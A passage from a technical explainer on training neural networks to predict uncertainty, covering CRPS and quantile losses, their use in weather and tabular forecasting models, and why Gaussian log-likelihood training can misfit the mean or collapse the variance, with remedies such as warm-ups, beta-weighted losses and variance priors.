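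The three self-pairs have a distance of zero, so including them understates the spread, and training with few samples would push the samples too close together. The "fair" version leaves them out, which gives 0.233 − 0.200 = 0.033. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) explain a flaw in this version in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*. If all samples but one equal the observed value, the last one can be anywhere without increasing the loss. They therefore train with a blend of 95% fair and 5% standard CRPS.

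Changing the loss does not fix an output distribution that has the wrong shape. For the two clusters at ±1, the Gaussian with the best CRPS has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2, even wider than the Gaussian with the best log-likelihood.

### The quantile loss

A network can also output quantiles directly. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the target stays below 90% of the time. For a level τ and a predicted quantile q, the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, is

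τ · (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is one million kroner too low has a loss of 0.9, and one that is a million too high has a loss of 0.1. Raising q slightly lowers the loss by 0.9 per unit for each outcome above q and raises it by 0.1 per unit for each outcome below. These effects cancel when 10% of outcomes lie above q, which makes q the 0.9 quantile. Training minimizes the sum of this loss over the chosen levels. The CRPS is exactly twice the quantile loss averaged over every level between 0 and 1, so training on a fine grid of quantiles approximates training on the CRPS.

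For the two clusters, the quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.9 are −1.08, −1.03, −0.97, −0.92, 0, 0.92, 0.97, 1.03 and 1.08. These nine numbers show the gap between the clusters, which a Gaussian can't represent. But they don't determine the distribution between neighboring quantiles. Interpolating linearly from −0.92 to 0 would put 10% of the probability in a region that is practically empty. The quantiles also don't determine the shape of the tails, and 20% of outcomes fall outside the outermost quantiles.

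The predicted quantiles can also be inconsistent, for example when the 0.8 quantile is above the 0.9 quantile. A common fix is to sort them. A finite list of quantiles doesn't determine a density, so computing a log-likelihood requires extra assumptions. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) interpolates between the quantiles and differentiates the curve numerically, so the loss it reports depends partly on the interpolation.

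The losses differ sharply on outliers. In the earlier example of 100 sales with the same input, one sale is off by 20. The table shows how much that sale widens the best prediction under each loss if the errors of the other 99 follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.

| Output and loss | Width with the outlier, relative to width without it |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, log-likelihood | 2.23 |
| Laplace, log-likelihood | 1.24 |
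| Student-t with ν = 3, log-likelihood | 1.03 |
| Gaussian, CRPS | 1.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, quantile loss | 1.02 |

The small numbers are desirable if the outlier is a typing error, but if it is real, the prediction leaves out the risk a lender cares about most. None of the distributions in the table describes that risk well. Even the widened Gaussian assigns practically zero probability to an error of 20 or more, and the Student-t assigns it about 1 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 100.

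### Weather models

Recent weather models mostly generate samples. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere and random noise, and each new draw of noise gives a different forecast. Meteorologists call the set of forecasts an ensemble, but all its members can come from one trained network, unlike those of a squared-error ensemble or a deep ensemble.

Sampling suits weather forecasting because the output is so large. In Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, one state of the atmosphere has about 78 million values. It is impractical to write down a joint density for that many values, but a network can still draw samples and be trained on their score. Lang and colleagues list several recent global models that train on the CRPS, including AIFS-CRPS, FGN, FourCastNet 3 and Huracan. *FourCastNet 3* (2025)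 justifies the choice on the grounds that the CRPS is a proper score.

The main alternative is diffusion, in which a network turns noise into a forecast through many small denoising steps. It produces realistic maps but needs many network evaluations per forecast. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) presents Astra, which is trained on a form of CRPS and needs one evaluation for each six-hour step. Astra matched the diffusion model GenCast on CRPS with 9.8% of the training compute. Kossaifi and colleagues trained the same basic design with diffusion, with a related method called stochastic interpolants, and with CRPS, and reported state-of-the-art skill from all three. The choice of loss may therefore not matter much for accuracy.

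The CRPS scores each location separately, so it can't penalise samples whose neighbouring values don't fit together. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) warns that individual forecasts can look spatially incoherent as a result. Choi and Hong compute the score on features from a frozen copy of their own network instead of on the raw values.

Lang and colleagues tried the energy score, which replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between whole maps. In a coarse version of AIFS-CRPS, with grid points roughly one degree apart, it gave broadly similar overall skill to CRPS training. In the tropics, scoring whole maps did somewhat worse, and scoring small neighbourhoods did somewhat better. Separate experiments with losses that explicitly treat large and small weather patterns gave more realistic maps. The study is preliminary,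 but it suggests that the success of these models doesn't depend on the pointwise CRPS.

### Time-series and tabular models

Time-series foundation models, which are trained once on many series and then applied to new ones, have moved from outputting densities to outputting quantiles. According to *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the earlier Lag-Llama outputs a Student-t distribution, MOIRAI a mixture, and Toto 1.0 a mixture of Student-t distributions. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that this last mixture worked at the original model size but was dropped because it became numerically unstable in larger models and diverged when predictions approached zero. The new version outputs nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and sorts them. The paper says that quantile outputs are now standard among the leading models because they are stable and well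 calibrated. *Falcon-X* (2026) and *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) also train on the quantile loss.

*Aurora-X* (2026) removes the fixed grid of quantile levels. Its network takes the level τ as an extra input, and training draws levels at random, so the user can request any quantile. The training does not prevent the quantiles from crossing.

Separate quantiles for each day don't describe how the days depend on one another. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) points out that they can't answer questions about a whole path, such as when demand will first exceed capacity. Separate forecasts for each series likewise omit the dependence between series. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) surveyed the training objectives of 18 models and found none that scored two series jointly.

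Some models for tables, such as the Oslo sales, use bins, and others use quantiles. The leading ones learn from huge numbers of synthetic tables and then predict on a new table without further training. TabPFN uses bins. Its latest version ranks first of 52 on ScoringBench, a benchmark that applies proper scoring rules to full predictive distributions, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the company Prior Labs. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, chose 999 quantiles. Their reason was similar to Imani and White's. In preliminary tests, the quantile loss gave a lower root mean squared error than either squared-error training or TabPFN's bins. Their point prediction is the average of the 999 quantiles. For a full distribution, they sort the quantiles and attach exponential tails at both ends.

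*TabReliBench* (2026) compared the models on 81 data sets by how far the share of observed values inside their 80% intervals was from 80%. TabICLv2 had an average rank of 3.99 and TabPFN-3.5 had 4.52 (lower is better), with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The older TabPFN v2, which uses bins like TabPFN-3.5, had 5.81. The gap between the two TabPFN versions is larger than the gap between TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2, so the choice between bins and quantiles probably doesn't decide the ranking.

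## Why can training with this loss give a poor fit?

The log-likelihood loss is lowest when a network outputs the true mean and variance, but training doesn't always reach that point. Gradient descent starts from random weights and follows the slope of the loss, which can become very shallow where a mean-variance network fits worst. The network then predicts the mean less accurately than it would after squared-error training, and its large predicted variance makes the poor fit look like noise in the data.

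### Large errors, small corrections

Training adjusts the two outputs according to the gradient of the loss with respect to each of them. For one observed value y, the gradients are

∂NLL/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂NLL/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

The gradient of half the squared error with respect to the predicted mean μ is μ − y, so squared-error training corrects the largest errors most strongly. The log-likelihood loss divides this gradient by the predicted variance. If the predicted prices of two flats are both 0.5 million kroner too low, with predicted variances of 0.1 and 1, the gradient for the first flat is ten times as large.

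Dividing each error by the predicted variance would be sensible if the variance described only noise. But the network learns the variance from the errors of its predicted mean, so the variance becomes large wherever the mean is bad, even if the noise is small. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 everywhere, training may fit one region of inputs down to the noise while predictions in another region are still typically off by 0.28. Once the predicted variances match the squared errors, they are 0.0001 in the good region and about 0.08 in the bad one. The gradient with respect to the predicted mean for a typical error then has a magnitude of 0.01/0.0001 = 100 in the good region and 0.28/0.08 = 3.5 in the bad one. Under squared error, the gradients would be proportional to 0.01 and 0.28, so the bad region's would be 28 times as large as the good region's instead of about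 28 times smaller.

The two regions share most of the network's weights, which move according to the sum of all the pulls. The bad region therefore improves slowly, its errors and predicted variance stay large, and its pull on the weights stays weak. Any improvement in the good region shrinks the variance there and strengthens its pull further. Seitzer and colleagues call this pattern "rich get richer". The gradient of the loss with respect to the variance also weakens as the variance grows, so even if the mean improves in the bad region, the variance is slow to follow.

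They also describe the effect as a change in the data. The log-likelihood loss moves the mean in the same direction as squared error would if each point were sampled with probability proportional to 1/σ². Points with a worse fit get a larger σ², so they are in effect sampled less often.

### The sine experiment

In the standard demonstration, Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on a very easy problem, y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates with squared error, but with the log-likelihood loss it still fitted the curve badly after ten million. They also tried other optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, with various settings, but none brought the root mean squared error below 0.1, although 0.01 is achievable. Larger networks and higher learning rates did somewhat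 better.

The network first found roughly the best straight line through the wave and matched the variance to the errors. This state is stable for a while because the points above and below the line pull the fit in opposite directions and cancel out. Randomness in the batches can break this balance, and the network began to fit the curve from the left. The variance there fell towards the noise level, and those points came to dominate the training. The effective probability of drawing a point from the badly fitted part fell to about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling. In that part, the hidden units stayed nearly linear in the input, which made the curve even harder to fit.

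This example is extreme because the noise is so low. A flat line through the wave has a mean squared error of about 0.08, so the predicted variance in the unfitted part is about 800 times the noise variance. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, the ratio would be only about 3. The loop should therefore cause the most trouble when a network has a complicated function to learn and the data have almost no noise, as in simulations of physical systems.

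Seitzer and colleagues found the same pattern in two such simulations. In one, a network predicts how an object will move when a robot arm acts on it. The log-likelihood loss gave some training points almost no weight, far less than they would have had if the weights had been computed from the errors of a squared-error network. In the other, an object slides along a line, and the data include both easy and hard cases. The network fitted the easy cases very precisely but fitted a long tail of hard ones poorly, and the hard ones mattered most because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions. Its root mean squared error was 0.0192, compared with 0.0068 for squared-error training.

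Sluijterman and colleagues reproduce the sine failure and add another explanation: the loss has many local minima. They illustrate this with 100 points from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and 100 points from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model has a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both. The mean can settle near 2, with a large variance for the second group, or near 5, with a large variance for the first. The average loss is about 0.70 in the first case and −0.10 in the second, so the second is much better. But with the best variances for each mean, the loss peaks when the mean is about 3.4, so gradient descent that starts with a lower mean will end up near 2.

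### Three phases from 1994

Nix and Weigend warned about this problem in 1994. They wrote that if the division by the variance has much influence early in training, local minima are a frequent result, because the network treats points with large initial errors as noisy and then learns little from them. Their remedy was the staged training behind their laser and artificial-data results. In detail, its three phases are:

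1. Split the data at random into halves A and B. Hold the variance constant and train the mean on A with squared error. Stop when the squared error on B is lowest.
2. Freeze those weights. Add the variance output and train it on B to predict the squared errors, starting from their average. Stop when the fit on A no longer improves.
3. Split the data afresh, unfreeze everything, and train on the full log-likelihood loss with one half. Stop when the loss on the other half is lowest.

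In their artificial problem, the mean is sin(3x)·sin(5x) and the variance is 0.02 + 0.25(1 − sin 5x)², for x between 0 and π/2. The standard deviation of the noise ranges from 0.14 to 1.01, so some regions are much more informative than others. The results on new points were:

| Stage | Squared error, as a share of the target's variance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| After phase 1 | 0.593 | 0.882 |
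| After phase 2 | 0.593 | 0.566 |
| After phase 3 | 0.570 | 0.462 |
| True mean and variance | 0.563 | 0.441 |

Phase 2 can't change the squared error, because the mean is frozen, but it removes most of the excess loss. Phase 3 also improves the mean, and closes about three quarters of the gap in squared error between phase 1 and the true function. Most of this gain is in the low-noise region, and the mean becomes slightly less accurate where the noise is high. So dividing by the variance, which ruins the sine fit, makes the mean more accurate overall here.

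### When dividing by the variance helps

Statisticians call this division inverse-variance weighting, and they recommend it for good reason. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 1. The plain average of the two readings has a standard deviation of 0.50, worse than the precise instrument alone. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance gives 0.0995, slightly better than the precise instrument's 0.1. The Gauss–Markov theorem generalises this to linear models. Sluijterman and colleagues use it to show that if the noise variances are known, the weighted fit's expected squared error on new data is no higher than the unweighted fit's.

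The theorem requires the variance of the noise, but early in training the network can only estimate it from the size of its own errors. While the predicted mean is still poor, the weighting favours regions that the network already fits well, which may not be the regions with little noise. Inverse-variance weighting is therefore desirable only once the remaining errors are mostly noise, and only if the user will accept some loss of accuracy in noisy regions. A bank that lends mostly against expensive flats with erratic prices might not accept this, even if the variation really is noise.

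Whether to down-weight a point with a large error depends on why the error is large, but the loss treats a mistyped price the same way as a penthouse that the network hasn't yet learned to price. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that no single loss is right for every task and that the modeller should choose the strength of the weighting.

### Training the mean first

The simplest fix, which dates from 1994, is to train only the mean at first, with the variance held constant, and then train both outputs. Sluijterman and colleagues call this a warm-up. All errors count equally during the warm-up, so no region falls behind because of its variance. In their experiments, a warm-up solved the sine problem.

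They also tested the warm-up on seven small public data sets, using separate subnetworks for the mean and the variance and a penalty on large weights (regularisation) to limit overfitting. When both subnetworks had the same penalty, the warm-up cut the root mean squared error from 8.87 to 1.00 on a data set about yachts and from 2.20 to 0.85 on one about the energy use of buildings. The error was slightly higher with the warm-up on Boston house prices (3.84 against 3.56) and simulated robot-arm data (0.0771 against 0.0717).

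Allowing different penalties for the two subnetworks helped about as much as a warm-up. It cut the error on the energy data to 0.47, and adding a warm-up did not reduce it further. The best penalty for the variance was usually the same as the penalty for the mean or about ten times larger. A strong penalty on the variance also let the network learn the sine without a warm-up, probably because it keeps the variance nearly constant while the mean is still poor.

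It is less clear whether to freeze the mean after the warm-up or train both outputs together. Nix and Weigend's results and the theory of inverse-variance weighting both favour joint training, but Sluijterman and colleagues found no consistent difference. With separate penalties, freezing the mean gave an error of 0.71 on the yacht data, against 0.92 for joint training, and 0.60 on the energy data, against 0.51. The uncertainty on the yacht figures is large enough that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

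If a warm-up ends while the network still fits some region badly, the loop can start there as soon as the variance begins to adapt.

### The β-weighted loss

Seitzer and colleagues instead change the weights during training. Their loss, β-NLL, multiplies the usual loss by a power of the predicted variance:

β-NLL = ⌊σ^(2β)⌋ · (log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mark a stop-gradient, which treats the enclosed quantity as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). With β = 0, this is the gradient of the ordinary log-likelihood loss. With β = 1, the variance cancels and the mean output receives the same gradient as under squared error. With β = 0.5, the gradient is the error divided by the standard deviation instead of the variance. In the sine problem, the weight of a fitted point relative to an unfitted one falls from about 800 at β =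 0 to 28 at β = 0.5 and 1 at β = 1.

Without the stop-gradient, the loss at β = 1 would be σ² log σ + (y − μ)²/2, which is lowest at σ ≈ 0.61 whatever the error, so the network would learn nothing about the variance. With the stop-gradient, the variance gradient is still zero exactly when σ² equals the squared error, so the best mean and variance for each input are the same as without the β weighting. The value of the β-weighted loss means little, though, and Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the ordinary log-likelihood.

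With β = 0.5 or 1, networks fitted the sine well. Results on 12 public data sets also improved, but unevenly. The table shows the number of data sets on which each method was the best or statistically tied with the best. It also gives detailed results for two of the data sets, on the energy use of buildings and the strength of concrete. Lower errors and losses are better.

| Training loss | Best or tied, accuracy | Best or tied, likelihood | Energy: error | Energy: NLL | Concrete: error | Concrete: NLL |
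|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 12 | – | 0.92 | – | 4.96 | – |
| Log-likelihood (β = 0) | 5 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.22 | 6.08 | 3.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 1.12 | 2.41 | 5.61 | 3.29 |
| β = 1 | 9 | 2 | 1.54 | 3.37 | 5.55 | 3.23 |
| Student-t likelihood | 5 | 10 | 2.26 | 2.46 | 5.82 | 3.07 |

Training with squared error gave the most accurate mean predictions, or tied for the most accurate, on every data set. The β-weighted loss usually came closer to that accuracy than the plain log-likelihood loss did, but on the yacht data β = 0.5 nearly doubled the error, from 1.22 to 2.35. The Student-t output had the best likelihoods but was no more accurate than the plain Gaussian. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that its heavier tails reduce the penalty when the predicted variance is wrong.

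The gains were larger on the robot-arm simulation, where the root mean squared error was 0.00163 for the plain loss, 0.00096 for β = 0.5 and 0.00103 for squared error. The plain loss was very sensitive to settings such as the network's size, while the β-weighted loss worked well across most of them. But more accurate predicted means sometimes came with worse distributions. When predicting depth from photographs, β = 0.5 reduced the error slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but raised the NLL from 4.52 to 7.50. Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point, which seems reasonable if the user checks both the error and the NLL.

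### Keeping the variance away from the mean

Even with β = 1, the variance still affects the mean indirectly. Most networks compute both outputs from shared layers, and the variance gradient changes those layers. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, remove this influence too. Their loss is

½(y − μ)² + log σ + (y − ⌊μ⌋)² / (2σ²), with σ computed from ⌊z⌋

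where z is the output of the shared layers. The squared-error term trains the shared layers and the mean. The remaining terms train only the final part of the network that outputs the variance, because the stop-gradients block every other path.

With this method, the gradients for the shared layers and the mean are identical to those of squared-error training. If a network trained this way and one trained on squared error start from the same weights and receive the same batches, their means are identical after every update. Stirn and colleagues call a method "faithful" if adding the variance output doesn't make the mean less accurate than in the same network without that output. Comparing against a network trained on squared error is a useful check for any mean-variance network, since the second network is easy to train and the comparison exposes a poor fit that the likelihood alone might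 not.

One experiment shows the difference with 500 points along a noisy curve. All but two have inputs between 2.5 and 7.5, and the two isolated points are at 0.5 and 9.5. The squared-error network fits both isolated points. The plain log-likelihood network quickly fits the points in the middle, but it accounts for its large error at 9.5 by predicting a large variance there and never learns to fit that point. The β-weighted loss with β = 0.5 still has some of this problem, but the β-weighted loss with β = 1 and the faithful loss do not.

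On 11 public data sets with targets rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the plain loss gave the best mean, or tied for it, on only one. Its root mean squared error on data about ship engines was 0.533, against 0.025 for squared error and the faithful loss. Stirn and colleagues count the faithful loss as best or tied on likelihood on all 11, but their count leaves out methods whose means were significantly worse than the baseline's. On average likelihood, the faithful loss beat the plain loss on only seven data sets and lost on four, including Boston house prices, where its negative log-likelihood was 17.4 against 2.0.

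The faithful loss can never fit the mean better than squared error does, so it gives up any benefit from inverse-variance weighting. By contrast, the β-weighted loss with β = 0.5 had a slightly lower error than the squared-error network (0.272 against 0.279) on one set of measurements of how well guide molecules for the gene-silencing tool Cas13 work.

The variance estimate may suffer more than the mean. The shared layers learn only the features needed to predict the mean, and the noise may depend on others. *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks* (Immer, Palumbo and colleagues) tests this with images of handwritten digits. Each image is rotated by a random angle, and the target is that angle plus noise. The standard deviation of the noise is 1 degree for the digit 0 and rises by 11 degrees per digit, to 100 degrees for the digit 9. The network therefore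 needs only the angle to predict the mean, but it must recognise the digit to predict the variance.

After training, they measured how well a linear classifier could read the digit from the network's last hidden layer. The accuracy was 52.2% for a network trained with constant variance and 51.3% for the faithful method, so the faithful network had learned no more about the digit than the constant-variance one. The β-weighted loss with β = 0.5 reached 71.6%. The test was designed to be hard for the faithful method, but results on molecules agree with it. Jordahn and colleagues found that the faithful loss gave a higher test NLL than the plain loss on all ten molecular properties. On the electronic energy discussed earlier, its NLL was −1.72, little better than the −1.69 from a constant variance.

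### The natural parameterisation

Immer and colleagues keep the log-likelihood loss but change what the network outputs. Instead of μ and σ², it outputs the two natural parameters of the Gaussian:

η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²)

For a flat with a mean of 4.2 million kroner and a variance of 0.35, these are 12 and −1.43. The user recovers the familiar quantities with σ² = −1/(2η₂) and μ = η₁σ². The loss is the same number as before for any given distribution, but its gradients are different:

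∂NLL/∂η₁ = μ − y

∂NLL/∂η₂ = σ² + μ² − y²

Neither gradient is divided by the variance. If η₂ stays fixed, a step in η₁ moves the mean by σ² times the size of the step, so the mean moves faster where the predicted variance is large. The loss is convex in η₁ and η₂ together, so for a single input any local minimum is also a global minimum. It isn't convex in the network's weights, so training can still get stuck.

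Immer and colleagues report that the natural parameterisation can be more stable to train. Their full method had the best result on the digit-reading test with rotated digits, at 76.8%. But that method also includes a Bayesian procedure that sets the regularisation automatically, so the natural parameterisation may explain only part of this result.

Other tests gave mixed results. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) compared three objectives on data without noise. The ordinary log-likelihood loss was the most accurate, even though it had failed to fit the sine, which also had no noise. Squared error came second and the natural parameterisation last. In Jordahn and colleagues' experiments, the natural parameterisation and the ordinary loss had similar errors on nearly every target.

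### Does the problem survive in large networks?

Those experiments cast doubt on how common the problem is today. Jordahn and colleagues trained modern networks on 13 targets: ten properties of molecules, the age of people in photographs, Californian house prices and the release years of songs. They expected to see the optimisation failures reported in earlier papers but mostly didn't. The plain log-likelihood loss gave a lower average absolute error than squared error on six targets, the same on two, and a higher one on five, by at most about 7%. For age, the average error was 4.86 years with the log-likelihood loss and 4.88 with squared error.

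Jordahn and colleagues decided when to stop each run by the accuracy of the mean on held-out data. Most of the molecular and photograph models then had variances that were far too small, and the researchers corrected these with one scaling factor fitted on held-out data. They conjecture that earlier researchers stopped training when the held-out likelihood was best. Shrinking variances can make that likelihood worse while the mean is still improving, so stopping at the best likelihood leaves a poor mean that looks like an optimisation failure.

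The conjecture is plausible for some published results, but it can't explain all of them. The sine network was still badly off after ten million updates. Sluijterman and colleagues trained every stage for a fixed 1,000 passes through the data, which they found was enough to converge, yet a warm-up still reduced one error from 8.87 to 1.00. However, they chose the regularisation by held-out likelihood, which could favour a poor mean in a similar way.

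Network size is probably part of the explanation. Jordahn and colleagues studied networks with enough capacity to fit every training point. Such networks can eventually fit the difficult regions too, even if those regions have little influence on the updates for much of the training. This is consistent with the sine experiment, where larger networks did better. A small network can't fit every region well, and the log-likelihood loss favors the regions with small predicted variances. A warm-up is therefore still worthwhile for small networks on nearly noiseless data.

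## Why do the predicted variances of large networks shrink towards zero?

Large networks usually overfit until their training errors almost vanish, and the log-likelihood loss then pushes the predicted variances towards zero. Errors on new inputs don't shrink along with the training errors, so the network can be wrong by many times its predicted standard deviation. A badly fitted mean has the opposite effect and makes the predicted variance too large.

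### A loss with no lower limit

For a training error r, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is r². It then equals log |r| + ½, again leaving out the constant 0.92. This is −1.80 for an error of 0.1, −4.11 for 0.01 and −6.41 for 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in the error lowers the loss by 2.3, without limit. Squared error can't fall below zero, so it can hardly decrease further once a network fits its training points.

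Suppose a network fits its training targets to within 0.01 and predicts a standard deviation of 0.01 for a new input, but its predicted mean is off by 1. The loss is log 0.01 + 1/(2 × 0.0001), or about 5,000. With a predicted standard deviation of 1, the loss would be 0.5. One such case among 1,000 test points raises the average loss by about 5.

The collapse speeds up as it proceeds. When the training error is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²). This is positive, so gradient descent always lowers the variance, and the gradient grows as the variance shrinks. It is 50 at a variance of 0.01 and 5,000 at 0.0001. The gradient for the mean is also divided by the variance, and Stirn and Knowles (2021) point out in *Variational Variance* that tiny errors can then cause very large weight updates and make training unstable.

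*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) explains that fitting a single point exactly is enough to drive the predicted variance towards zero there, provided that the variance can drop at that input without changing much at its neighbours. A smooth curve through the middle of a cloud of points is likely to hit at least one of them almost exactly, so smoothing the mean doesn't remove the risk. The paper also shows that the loss has no valid stationary point. The gradients with respect to the mean and variance are both zero only if the mean equals the target and the variance equals the squared error, which is then zero, and a Gaussian with zero variance has no density.

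The variance can't collapse this way for the three identical flats that sold for 3.6, 4.0 and 5.0 million kroner, because one mean can't match three prices. But the average squared distance from their own mean, 0.35, tends to understate the variance among all such flats, because the sample mean is closer to these three prices than the true mean is. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N corrects for this and gives 0.52. With a single flat, N − 1 is zero, so the variance can't be estimated. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, make the same point about neural networks. Nearly every flat in a real data set has a unique combination of inputs, so a network can estimate the noise only by pooling similar flats, which it doesn't do if it is flexible enough to match each price separately.

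The small constant that many implementations add to the variance helps little. A minimum variance of one millionth keeps the loss from falling below about −6.9, but a test error of 1 can still produce a loss of 500,000. A minimum is useful only if it is close to the real noise level. Nix and Weigend could set such a minimum for their laser data because they knew the rounding error, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for flat prices.

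### Regularising the mean and the variance

The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation. Wong-Toi and colleagues used one network for the mean and another for the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, and gave each its own penalty on large weights:

ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ) · [γ · (sum of squared mean weights) + (1 − γ) · (sum of squared precision weights)]

Both ρ and γ lie between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ sets how much the data count relative to the penalties, and ρ = 1 gives the ordinary loss. The parameter γ sets the mean's share of the total penalty.

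They trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on simulated curves and small public data sets. They tried 22 values of each strength, with six runs per combination, and trained only the mean for the first half of each run. They call the resulting map a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a material is solid, liquid or gas. It has five regions:

| Regularisation | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
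|---|---|---|
| Very strong on both | Constant, ignores the data | Constant, ignores the data |
| Strong, mostly on the mean | Nearly flat | Treats the signal as noise |
| Weaker, almost all on the mean | Smooth | Matches each training error separately |
| Very weak, or almost none on the mean | Passes through the training points | Close to zero |
| In between | Follows the signal | Follows the noise |

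Only the last region is useful, and it is fairly narrow. Some boundaries are abrupt, so a small change in one strength can turn a flat mean into one that passes through nearly every training point.

To check whether the map depends on the network design, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions, penalised their slopes instead of their weights, and solved the problem numerically. The map had the same general shape, but its boundaries were less sharp. The boundaries also move from one data set to another, so settings that work well on one can't be assumed to work on the next.

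Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, prove for these smooth functions that the loss has no lower limit if only the mean or only the precision is penalised. An unpenalised mean can pass through every point. The variance can then shrink towards zero equally at all inputs, and a penalty on the slope of the precision doesn't prevent this because a constant precision has no slope. An unpenalised precision can spike wherever the mean hits a point. With both penalties, the paper proves that a solution exists only under the assumption that the precision has an upper limit, which amounts to a minimum variance.

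Searching over both strengths takes a lot of computation, since 22 values of each give 484 combinations. Wong-Toi and colleagues instead search only the line ρ = 1 − γ. At ρ = 0.1, the penalty on the mean is 8.1 times as heavy as the loss and the penalty on the precision is 0.9 times as heavy. At ρ = 0.9, these ratios are 0.011 and 0.1. The line runs from heavy smoothing, mostly of the mean, to light smoothing, mostly of the precision, and their theory suggests that it always crosses the useful region. They find the point on the line with the most accurate mean and the point where the predicted standard deviation best matches the size of the errors, then use the setting halfway between the two.

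The evidence for this search is weaker than the evidence for the map itself. On the concrete data, with targets rescaled to a variance of 1, the model from the search had a squared error of 0.11, against 14.99 for the β-weighted loss with β = 0.5. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1, so the β-weighted network had failed completely, and beating it shows only that the search avoids a similar failure. On Boston house prices, the model from the search had an error of 1.22, which is no better than predicting the average. It did well on the yacht data (0.01) and on power plant output, where its error of 0.04 was close to the 0.03 of the β-weighted loss.

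### Priors on the variance

Unlike a penalty on the weights, a prior on the variance restrains it directly, by specifying in advance which variances are plausible. In Stirn and Knowles's method, the network outputs a mean and a Gamma distribution over the precision (the inverse variance) for each input. The loss is the log-likelihood loss averaged over this distribution, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution and a fixed prior. As the expected precision grows, the divergence eventually grows in proportion to it, while the log-likelihood improves only logarithmically. The total loss therefore has a minimum at a finite precision.

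If the prior is a Gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the best predicted variance for a training error r works out as

σ² = (2b + r²) / (2a − 1)

With a = 2 and b = 1, this is (2 + r²)/3, so a perfect fit gives a variance of 0.67 instead of zero.

The drawback is that more data don't reduce the prior's influence. In most Bayesian models, enough data eventually outweigh the prior, but here the prior is applied again at every training point. Suppose the predicted mean is exactly right. With the prior above, the best predicted variance is 2 if the true noise variance is 4, and 0.67 if the true variance is 0.01, regardless of how much data there is. A prior that is badly wrong for the data can therefore do more harm than the problem it solves.

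The choice of prior strongly affected Stirn and Knowles's results. On a data set on building energy use, the plain mean-variance network had a test NLL of 0.48. A prior made from a fixed mixture of Gamma distributions raised this to 4.52, but adjusting the mixture during training lowered it to −0.49. The adjustable version had the best likelihood on five of ten public data sets, and the plain network on none. A Student-t output with no prior was best on three, so heavier tails probably account for part of the adjustable version's gain over the plain network.

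Detlefsen and colleagues also let the network output a distribution over the variance, though without a fixed prior. They filled each training batch with groups of neighbouring inputs, so that several nearby targets inform the variance at once. These two changes helped most in their tests. Their full method had the best likelihood on 10 of 13 data sets, and the plain network always came last. But when Stirn and Knowles tested the same method, it had a worse likelihood than the plain network on all ten of their data sets. Nobody has explained the disagreement, and it is a good reason to distrust small differences on these benchmarks.

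### Fitting the variance on held-out data

Tuning penalties and priors means retraining the network for each new setting, which Jordahn and colleagues argue is often impractical for very large networks. They also doubt that the mean should be regularised at all, because test error can keep falling after a very large network fits every training point. On this view, only the variance needs correcting.

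Their repair is the second phase of Nix and Weigend's 1994 procedure, which freezes the mean and fits the variance on held-out data. The errors there are still realistic, and they can't shrink while the variance adapts to them. Jordahn and colleagues drop the third phase, in which the mean and variance train together, so the method also works on a network that someone else has already trained. It has four steps:

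1. Train an ordinary network on squared error and freeze it.
2. Run the held-out inputs through the network and store the hidden units of several layers, not just the last.
3. For each of these layers, fit a linear variance head, σ² = softplus(w · z), where z is the list of hidden units and w is a list of weights. Choose w to minimise the log-likelihood loss on the held-out targets.
4. For a new input, average the Gaussians from all the heads. They share the same mean but have different variances, so the average has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

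Jordahn and colleagues call the last step an ensemble, but there is still only one network and one predicted mean.

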